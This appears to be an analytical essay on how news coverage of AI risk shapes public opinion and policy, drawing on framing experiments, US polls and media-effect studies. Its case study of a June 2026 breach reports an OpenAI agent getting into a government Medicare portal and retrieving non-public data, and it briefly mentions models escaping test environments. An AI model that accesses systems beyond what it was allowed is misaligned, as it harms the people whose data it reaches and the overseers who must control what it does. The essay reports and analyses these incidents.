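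Participants in every group thought catastrophe less likely than present harms. Oddly, they rated its impact, if it happened, about the same as that of present harms. They may have rated present harms so near the top of the scale that there was little room above them, or they may have found a catastrophe hard to picture.

### Longer articles and workplace robots

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 people several pages to read, mainly to test whether it matters when articles describe AI as if it were a person. One version of a passage said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made little or no difference to readers' views, at least straight away.

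To check that reading could change anyone's mind in a single sitting, the researchers gave another 97 people a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles. One excerpt suggested that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, these readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factor for the first change was 147,324, meaning the answers were that many times more probable if the packet had an effect than if it had none. This measures the strength of the evidence for an effect, not its size. The result on loss of control was inconclusive, and views on whether AI would replace human workers probably didn't change.

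The finding about safety testing is less reliable than it looks. To avoid repetition, the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading. They also compared readers of the Doomsday packet only with their own earlier answers. If the second set of questions prompted more doubt, confidence would have fallen whatever people read. The question about AI's effect on society didn't have this problem. The readers were also unusually attentive, since the researchers paid them $16.50 each and excluded anyone who missed more than two of nine comprehension questions.

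An experiment on factory robots shows how an article can affect readers' opinion of the article far more than their opinion of its subject. For Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026), in *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, 1,151 people of working age in Germany each read one short, invented newspaper story about robots that work alongside people. The story was either positive or negative and concerned jobs, safety or workers' autonomy. On a scale from 0 to 1, the slant had an effect of 0.383 on how readers rated the article and 0.050 on how they rated the robots. Readers of positive stories put the robots' overall value at 60.0 out of 100, and readers of negative stories put it at 56.8. (The paper's averages for perceived risk run the opposite way from its text, probably because they are scores for perceived safety.)

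The study also provides some evidence that the slant changed how readers combined their beliefs about the robots, as well as the beliefs themselves. Among people who had read a negative story, seeing benefits in the robots raised their overall opinion less if they also saw large risks. Among those who had read a positive story, seeing benefits raised it by the same amount however large they thought the risks were.

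But this test varied the claims as well as the emphasis. One version of the safety story said serious injuries would fall by 30%, and the other said they would rise by 30%. A reader who changes her mind after reading that injuries will rise is responding sensibly to what looks like a fact. The headlines about AI catastrophe have the same problem, because they contain claims as well as a slant. The effects that researchers call framing are often partly responses to information, which makes them less troubling if the information is true.

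### After the survey closes

All of these experiments measured opinions within a single session, when the text was still fresh. A week later, participants will have forgotten some of what they read and will be thinking about other subjects. They may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for during the session.

Suppose an article raises a reader's concern by 0.28 points and half of the remaining effect disappears each week. After four weeks, less than 0.02 points remain. If she reads a similar article every week, the effects accumulate, and her concern just after each article approaches 0.28 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.56 points above its starting level. A survey that shows people a single article can therefore overstate that article's lasting effect and understate the effect of years of coverage. If the reader also sees an equally strong reassuring article each week, the two effects will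 roughly cancel out.

Real news usually comes with competing messages. A warning from a researcher who has left Anthropic reaches the public in the same week as the president's claim that it is a hoax. This may be one reason Barabas and Jerit found weaker effects from real Medicare announcements than from texts shown in a survey. The study of Fox News hosts suggests that a steady message from a trusted source can have a much larger effect.

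People may also react most strongly the first time they hear an argument. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard. The median estimate of existential risk, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%, with a smaller shift among people who already knew the subject. Attendees had chosen to come, and there was no comparison group, so the 20-point rise is weak evidence about newspaper readers. The difference by familiarity is more useful, because if the same pattern holds for the general public, experiments from early 2024 may overstate how much one more headline could change opinion in late 2026, when far more people have already heard the argument.

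### Do warnings of extinction lead anyone to act?

Some campaigners who fear an AI catastrophe have concluded that they should talk about other issues instead. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) gives psychological reasons why extinction is a poor campaign message. People avoid reminders of death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic. They also respond best to what they can connect with their own lives, which is hard with an AI takeover because nobody has experienced one.

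In October 2025, the campaigners tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. On average, messages about jobs did best and those about existential risk did worst.

Forced choices rank messages but don't show whether any of them works. If 30% of people would sign a petition after reading about jobs and 28% after reading about extinction, a campaign that chose extinction would lose few signatures. If the figures were 3% and zero, neither message would be much use. The survey would rank jobs first in both cases, and it didn't measure whether anyone signed anything. The campaigners' own focus groups also give reason for caution about the jobs message, because people who worried about their jobs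 rarely connected the worry with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The lead organisation, the Seismic Foundation, is an advocacy group and not neutral, but its members fear extinction themselves and would presumably have been glad to find that saying so worked.

A little evidence comes from behaviour. Trippenbach and colleagues found that hardly anyone searched for "AI regulation" until late August 2025, when newspapers ran stories about suicides linked to chatbots, so news can evidently get people to look something up. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that small towns have had to move meetings about data centres outdoors to fit everyone in, while even the largest AI safety protest was smaller than that turnout would suggest. But a town meeting is nearby and concerns a decision the council is about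 to make. Someone equally worried about extinction has no such meeting to attend, so the difference in turnout may be due more to opportunity than to the message.

The forum post says that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, but Trippenbach and colleagues say that it held steady at around 60%. Both cite the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey. That survey took place in June 2025, so the post's 67% figure probably comes from a different, earlier survey, perhaps with a different question.

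Older experiments on policy found that texts could raise support for regulation, but only under favourable conditions. A 2024 study by Heinrich and Witko, summarised in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), found that stressing job losses increased support among people who knew more about technology. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* recommended vivid stories after a 2023 experiment with short texts drafted by ChatGPT. In a pilot study by Wilson, 80% of participants said they had become more supportive of federal rules after about three minutes of reading. This is weak evidence, because asking people whether a text has just changed their minds practically suggests the answer.

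Bullock and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of Americans and found that people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to favour slowing it down or banning some of it. People who trusted the government were also more likely to favour these measures, while those who trusted AI companies were less likely to. A survey taken once can't show whether raising perceived risk would raise support for rules, and the experiments on the climate consensus are a reason to doubt that it would.

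### What Americans think now

The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research surveyed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. Of these, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

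The polls show no sign that the events of the summer and September made the public as a whole more worried about the pace of AI. The survey took place during some of the most alarming AI coverage ever published, but its 64% is close to the 63% that Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports for February, before Mythos, the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation. Pew also let people answer "not sure", and 16% did. If half of them would otherwise have chosen "too quickly", Pew's figure would have been 71%, which is what YouGov found in early May.

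Average opinion can stay stable while groups move in opposite directions. Around the end of May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC survey four months later, the figures were 76% and 54%, so the gap grew from 5 points to 22. Between the two polls, Trump opposed a slowdown and dismissed the extinction fears. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also shows a wide gap in September, when 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious. This pattern is consistent with each party's supporters listening to different messages. The comparison between YouGov and AP-NORC is only suggestive, because the pollsters recruit people differently and may have worded their questions differently.

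*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys with random samples. In all five, more people viewed AI negatively than positively, but the margin depended heavily on the question. Pew found that 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned, while 37% chose the middle answer it offered. Quinnipiac University found that 55% expected more harm than good and 34% expected more good.

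The longest series comes from Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026).

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all of the increase came between 2022 and 2023. News coverage of AI surged at about the same time, which fits the idea, cited in *AI as We Describe It* (2025), that public attitudes to a new technology can "mirror the news media's stance". But coverage rose because ChatGPT had come out, and millions of people were trying it for themselves, so the poll can't separate the effect of the coverage from the effect of using ChatGPT. Since 2023, the news has grown much more dramatic, but concern has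 barely changed.

On other questions, by contrast, Gallup (2026) found that attitudes improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, most of all among young adults. According to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, the share of respondents who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40%. Gallup did this survey in early May, so the summer's alarms can't explain that change either.

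A Quinnipiac poll from September 2026 found that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk. That seems fair, but the poll doesn't measure how large they think the risk is, since even someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% has good reason to be very concerned.

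American opinion is also unusual. In 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed, more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*).

### Other reasons to worry

People can form opinions about AI by using it. About one in four American adults now use a chatbot every day, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows daily personal use rising from 14% to 21% between April and November 2025. If using AI reassured people, concern should have fallen as use grew. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, describes what Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West", in which people in wealthy countries with many daily users tend to fear more for the future. Those countries differ from others in many ways besides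 their use of AI, so the pattern doesn't show that using it makes people afraid.

Following the same people over time is a better method. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year. They reported becoming more dependent on AI, while on five-point scales their positive attitudes toward it fell from 3.84 to 3.65 and their negative attitudes from 3.45 to 3.17. The group was small, and people willing to answer surveys for a year may not be typical. No panel study from 2026 appears to have tracked both people's news reading and their views of AI, which researchers would need to do to see whether one changes before the other.

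Worry about jobs is a more obvious cause. In Quinnipiac University's poll *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), seven in ten Americans said AI would reduce the number of jobs, and the youngest adults were the most pessimistic. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 around the clock. He was describing something that hadn't happened yet, so it is hard to say whether a worry like his comes from news coverage or arises independently of it.

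Household bills matter too. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* cites a Politico poll in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, ahead of blackouts at 24% and job losses at 21%. Support for a local data centre dropped from 37% to 23% if it would add $5 a month to the respondent's bill. Such a large drop from one short piece of information supports the campaigners' view that people respond to what affects their own lives.

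Distrust may explain several of these worries, as Amodei argued. In the five countries the Seismic Foundation surveyed, 42% of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did. Women and people with lower incomes were more worried about AI than average. Trippenbach and colleagues think many people see AI as part of a system that already isn't working for them. If so, better reporting on safety tests would probably not reduce public worry much, though it might change what people worry about.

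### Where people hear about AI, and what they know

How much the press shapes public opinion on AI depends partly on how many people get their AI news from it. No current survey seems to measure this for AI risk in particular, or to separate newspapers and television from social media, podcasts and chatbots. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that AI safety groups, which used to concentrate on persuading elite institutions, have begun working with online video creators. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, one such group, told the paper that creators are a big part of how the public gets information. Some people also ask AI itself. In the AP-NORC survey, 21% of adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue in the midterm elections.

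A creator's video may be based on a newspaper's reporting, so even a good survey of where people hear about AI would not fully show where the information comes from.

Surveys of public knowledge mostly measure how much people think they know. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 45% of Americans felt they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI and 19% felt they knew hardly anything, compared with 47% and 17% in April 2025. These differences could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign of the large increase one might expect after a year of heavy coverage and rising use. People may also judge themselves more harshly as they learn how much there is to know. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of earlier surveys, found that awareness and familiarity were growing but uneven.

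Self-ratings don't distinguish readers who understand the subject from those who have only heard a lot about it. To test understanding properly, researchers would ask about facts the press has reported, such as whether a company's own models have broken out of a test environment, or whether most AI researchers expect human extinction. Many of the 73% who are concerned about human survival might answer both questions correctly, or neither. A newspaper could also use the results to see which parts of its coverage readers had taken in.

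## How coverage reaches policy

News coverage can affect policy without changing many readers' minds, because officials follow the news too. It can prompt people to ask about a subject, and politicians respond to them. Officials can also react to the coverage itself. A minister who sees AI on the evening news expects questions the next morning and wants something to announce, whatever voters think. A reporter can also reveal facts that officials lacked, as The Information may have done with its article on OpenAI's Astra model.

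Coverage can affect policy by changing public opinion, by prompting officials to react directly, or by giving them new facts, and the evidence for each route differs. In the first case, opinion should change before officials act. In the second, an official can act within a day, and an exaggerated story may work as well as an accurate one. In the third, an article can matter even if hardly anyone reads it, provided the right official does. Newsroom cuts probably do the most damage to the supply of new facts, since a rewritten press release can attract attention but gives a regulator no information the company hasn't already released.

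Sometimes the press instead follows what politicians are already doing, as Bennett's theory of indexing predicts. Influential politicians had spoken out about Somalia before television decided to cover it, according to research by Mermin quoted in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007). Yet people often cite the 1992 American intervention there as a case of television driving foreign policy. A third possibility is that reporters and officials both respond to the same event, such as a large earthquake. In all of these cases coverage and policy action increase together, so the correlation alone can't show what caused what.

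### Articles published on a coin flip

In *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) got around this problem by randomizing when articles appeared. They recruited 48 mostly small news outlets, such as The Progressive and High Country News, and 33 of the 48 took part in the main experiment.

For each trial, the researchers chose one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration or climate. Two to five outlets agreed on a narrower subject, which the researchers approved, and each wrote about it in its usual way. The researchers then picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected little other news on the subject and flipped a coin to decide which week the articles would run. The other week served as the comparison. They ran 35 trials between October 2014 and March 2016 and counted posts on Twitter.

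On the first day, the number of posts about the whole policy area rose by 19.4%. The effect faded to about zero by the sixth day. Over the week, the articles produced about 13,166 extra posts, equal to 62.7% of an average day's volume but only about 10% of the volume for all six days. For example, if people normally write 20,000 posts a day about immigration, or 120,000 in six days, the articles would add about 12,500.

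More people joined in, so the increase didn't come only from the same people posting more. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points towards the view in the articles. Democrats and Republicans responded about equally. But the size of the effect is uncertain. King and colleagues stopped running trials once the result reached the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and they give a rough range from about zero to twice their estimate.

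Larger outlets may have larger effects. When the New York Times published an unexpected story about fracking and drinking water, discussion of water quality rose by more than 300% for a day. That was an informal observation of one story, chosen because little else was happening. *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) later reported four experiments with a major outlet, on subjects including crime and the economy, and describes the influence as "limited" in its title.

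The 2017 experiment is very good evidence that articles cause discussion, but it didn't test whether they affect law. The researchers counted posts and didn't record whether any legislator read one, changed a vote or introduced a bill. The design also couldn't have detected a slow effect, because it compares neighbouring weeks. If an article published in the first week changed a senator's mind for good, the senator would hold the new view in both weeks and the comparison would show no difference. Laws usually take months or years, while the effect on discussion lasted less than a week. AI wasn't among the 11 policy areas studied.

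### Disaster relief during the Olympics

In May 1999 a storm in India killed 278 people and affected 40,000. On the same day a student shot and wounded six classmates near Atlanta, a month after the Columbine school massacre, and American television networks covered the shooting but not the storm. The American government gave the storm's victims no relief. A year earlier, when there was less competing news, a storm in India had killed 250 people and also affected 40,000. The networks covered that storm. Two days later the American ambassador declared it a disaster, and its victims received relief.

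Two storms are weak evidence, but Eisensee and Strömberg looked for the same pattern in 5,212 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. The networks covered about 10% of them, and the United States gave relief to 19%. Severe disasters get more coverage and more relief, so they needed something that changed the coverage without changing the need for relief. They used the Olympic Games, which take up news time. They also measured how many minutes each day's broadcasts gave to their top three stories. On the day of the O. J. Simpson verdict, those stories took up an average of 16 and a half minutes of a half-hour programme.

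To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, suppose the networks normally cover 12% of disasters but only 6% during the Olympics, and the share receiving relief falls from 20% to 17%. Out of every hundred disasters, six lose coverage and three lose relief. If the Games affect relief only by crowding out news, then coverage made the difference for half of the disasters that lost coverage (3 / 6 = 50%).

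Officials were less likely to declare disasters during the Olympics and when other big stories filled the news, even after the researchers accounted for the numbers of people killed and affected. They describe the effect of coverage as large. The weak point is the assumption that competing news affects relief only through coverage. A war could fill the evening news and also keep diplomats too busy to deal with a flood. The Olympics are a better test because they are less likely to occupy diplomats.

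Eisensee and Strömberg couldn't tell why news coverage led to more disaster relief. Coverage may have led citizens to lobby for relief, or officials may have wanted the good publicity. It seems least likely that coverage gave officials new information, because an American ambassador in India would learn about a storm that killed 250 people there without American television.

Coverage also biased relief towards certain kinds of disaster. A drought had to kill 40,000 times as many people as a volcanic eruption to have the same chance of network coverage. Fetzer and Garg (2025) found a similar pattern in 135 million articles published since 2016, where earthquakes and wildfires got much more attention than droughts and floods. If AI coverage works the same way, a break-in at a named government agency will get a response sooner than a gradual loss of the ability to monitor AI systems, even if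 the loss is more dangerous.

Decisions about disaster relief are unusually easy to influence. One ambassador could declare a disaster under existing authority and immediately commit up to $25,000. An AI law needs a majority of legislators and usually has well-funded opponents. The result therefore applies best to actions a government can take quickly without a legislative vote, such as setting up a taskforce, ordering a review or announcing a summit.

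### Politicians whom nobody covers

The press can also affect policy by monitoring politicians, even when no single story stands out. James Snyder and David Strömberg tested this in *Press Coverage and Political Accountability* (2010), using the mismatch between newspaper markets and American congressional districts. A newspaper has good reason to cover a member of Congress if nearly all its readers live in that member's district, but little reason if its readers are spread across ten districts.

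The fit between newspapers and a district is each newspaper's share of local sales multiplied by the share of its readers who live in the district, added up across newspapers. If one newspaper accounts for 60% of sales in a county and has 90% of its readers in the district, and another accounts for the other 40% and has 10% of its readers there, the fit is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. Politicians don't usually draw district boundaries to suit newspapers, so the fit should have little to do with how hard a member works.

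Where the fit was poor, newspapers wrote less about the local member of Congress, and voters were less able to name, describe or rate that member. These members testified at fewer congressional hearings and were less likely to vote against their party, and their areas received less federal spending. Of the three studies, this one provides the best evidence that ordinary coverage affects what legislators do. It complements the Craigslist study, in which newspapers that lost advertising cut their political reporting first.

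Neither study concerns AI. But if the pattern still holds, a member of Congress not covered by a local reporter is more likely to follow the party line on AI rules and less likely to question companies at hearings. Newsroom cuts could therefore weaken oversight of AI even where the remaining newspapers publish many stories about it.

### The extinction statement and the British summit

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that called for the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority, as it should nuclear war and pandemics. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Eight days later, Britain announced that it would host the first global summit on AI safety. The British government had already begun to act on the issue before the statement appeared,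 so the timing does not show that the headlines caused the summit.

| 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | An open letter from the Future of Life Institute calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models |
| 29 March | A British white paper proposes a "pro-innovation" approach that relies on existing regulators |
| 24 April | Britain announces £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models |
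| 24 May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. His office says they discussed risks including existential threats |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes the statement |
| 7 June | Britain announces the summit |
| 1–2 November | The summit takes place at Bletchley Park. Britain, the United States, China and 25 other countries, along with the European Union, sign a declaration, and Britain announces an AI Safety Institute |

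The Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement on extinction risk gave British ministers no new facts about AI. Three of its signatories had discussed the subject with Rishi Sunak in person six days earlier. For reporters, the statement was close to a perfect information subsidy, meaning ready-made material that saves them work, because it was short enough to print whole and signed by people they already knew.

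Officials reacted to the coverage. Sunak told reporters that people would be concerned by the reports and that he wanted to reassure the public that the government was looking at the matter carefully. The headlines probably also made it easier for Sunak, a prime minister who favoured light regulation, to hold a summit about the dangers of AI without seeming eccentric.

Without the coverage, Britain would probably still have held some kind of international meeting on AI. It announced the summit eight days after the statement, which is very little time to conceive of one and consult allies, so planning had probably already begun. But the meeting might have come later, or with more time for trade and less for catastrophic risk.

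Nobody outside the government can say when officials first proposed the summit, or separate the influence of the headlines from that of the private meeting. The signatories had access to both the newspapers and the prime minister. Ian Hogarth's appointment is just as ambiguous. Hogarth, an investor, published an essay in the Financial Times in April 2023 that called for slowing the race to "God-like AI", and in June the government chose him to lead its taskforce. The essay may have got him the job, or officials may already have known him and his views.

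The summit produced a declaration and an institute but no law. The institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, later tested Claude Mythos Preview.

### The Medicare breach

The breach of an Australian government website in June 2026 is much better documented. The website, run by the agency Services Australia, publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into the site and retrieved both public and non-public data. Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages.

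| 2026 | Event | Who knew of the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Canberra) | The agent breaches the portal | Nobody |
| Mid-July | The government announces a national AI framework | Nobody |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | OpenAI |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for tip-offs from the public | OpenAI |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff find the email in a daily check | The agency |
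| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute | Senior officials |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese reveals the breach in New York | The public |
| 28 September | OpenAI apologises | |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appears before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney | |
| 10 November | The government announces plans for an AI safety regulator | |
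| 23 November | A minister releases the emails and text messages | |

*OpenAI breached Australian government site in June, PM Albanese reveals* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the agency about the breach and the prime minister told the public. The first stories therefore followed a politician's announcement rather than reporters' own discovery. Eisensee and Strömberg warn about this kind of case, in which officials alert the press to a problem they already want to act on. Albanese may have thought that people had a right to know, but announcing the breach during a United Nations meeting was also a good way to build support for new rules.

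Even so, officials were already thinking about coverage before the first article appeared. According to Information Age, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to. Officials can react to coverage they expect, and a study that compares the dates of articles with the dates of decisions would miss this effect.

Once the story was out, coverage kept up the pressure. The Nightly's *‘Science fiction’* (2026) carried experts' calls for urgent regulation the next day. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, describes OpenAI's warning as a five-paragraph email sent 84 days after the breach and signed "Best". The email, which ministers had released, made the company look careless. The government's own slowness became fully public only later, when the minister released the other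 messages at a senator's request. The government had announced the regulator two weeks before that release, so those revelations can't have prompted it.

Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator would be able to penalise companies that refused independent checks of their models or failed to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the breach. One recommendation was to consider criminal penalties, and the review suggested a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models causing harm.

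Australia would probably have passed some AI legislation even without the OpenAI breach. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026), a Reuters report, says the government was already toughening its language and preparing AI laws to start in 2027. Australian companies already had to disclose intrusions within 72 hours, so a similar duty for AI developers would have been a small step. But SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call* (2026) described the July framework as covering copyright, education, the workforce and energy. The breach seems to have made safety a much higher priority, and ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), an Associated Press report, presents the regulator as a direct response to the breach.

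The effect of the coverage is harder to separate from the effect of the breach. Even without coverage, officials would have known about the breach and would very likely have ordered some kind of review in private. Coverage probably made the response faster and more public. It may also explain why an OpenAI executive faced questions in Sydney within two weeks, although other inquiries into AI were already under way. Henry Fraser, a technology law researcher, told Reuters that the government seemed to have decided that "the local politics of people's concerns" favoured action. If so, the government was responding partly to public attention, or at least to its own guess about it.

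The direct harm was small. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the agent had reached aggregated statistics but no individual's medical data, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). Albanese later called the direct implications minor. But a government can reasonably treat a small breach as a warning, since the same kind of agent might reach patients' records next time. The size of the response is therefore not necessarily another case of policy following the news instead of the damage.

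The government has not released its full review, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. Press attention may have influenced OpenAI's decision to report the breach. The company sent its email in the same month that researchers exposed its agents' posts on a German wiki, when journalists were starting to report on its silence about incidents. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the company's handling of the matter, and Bot Mutiny reports the company's explanation that it had wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account. That explanation may be true even if press attention also influenced the decision.

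Parliament also hasn't passed the legislation yet, so the case shows only that a government changed its plans. A better test would borrow the Olympics method and compare AI incidents that became public on busy news days with similar ones that became public on quiet days. If governments responded more often to the incidents revealed on quiet days, coverage would be the most likely reason. There are only a few dozen public incidents, most from a single company, so it will be some time before anyone can run this test.
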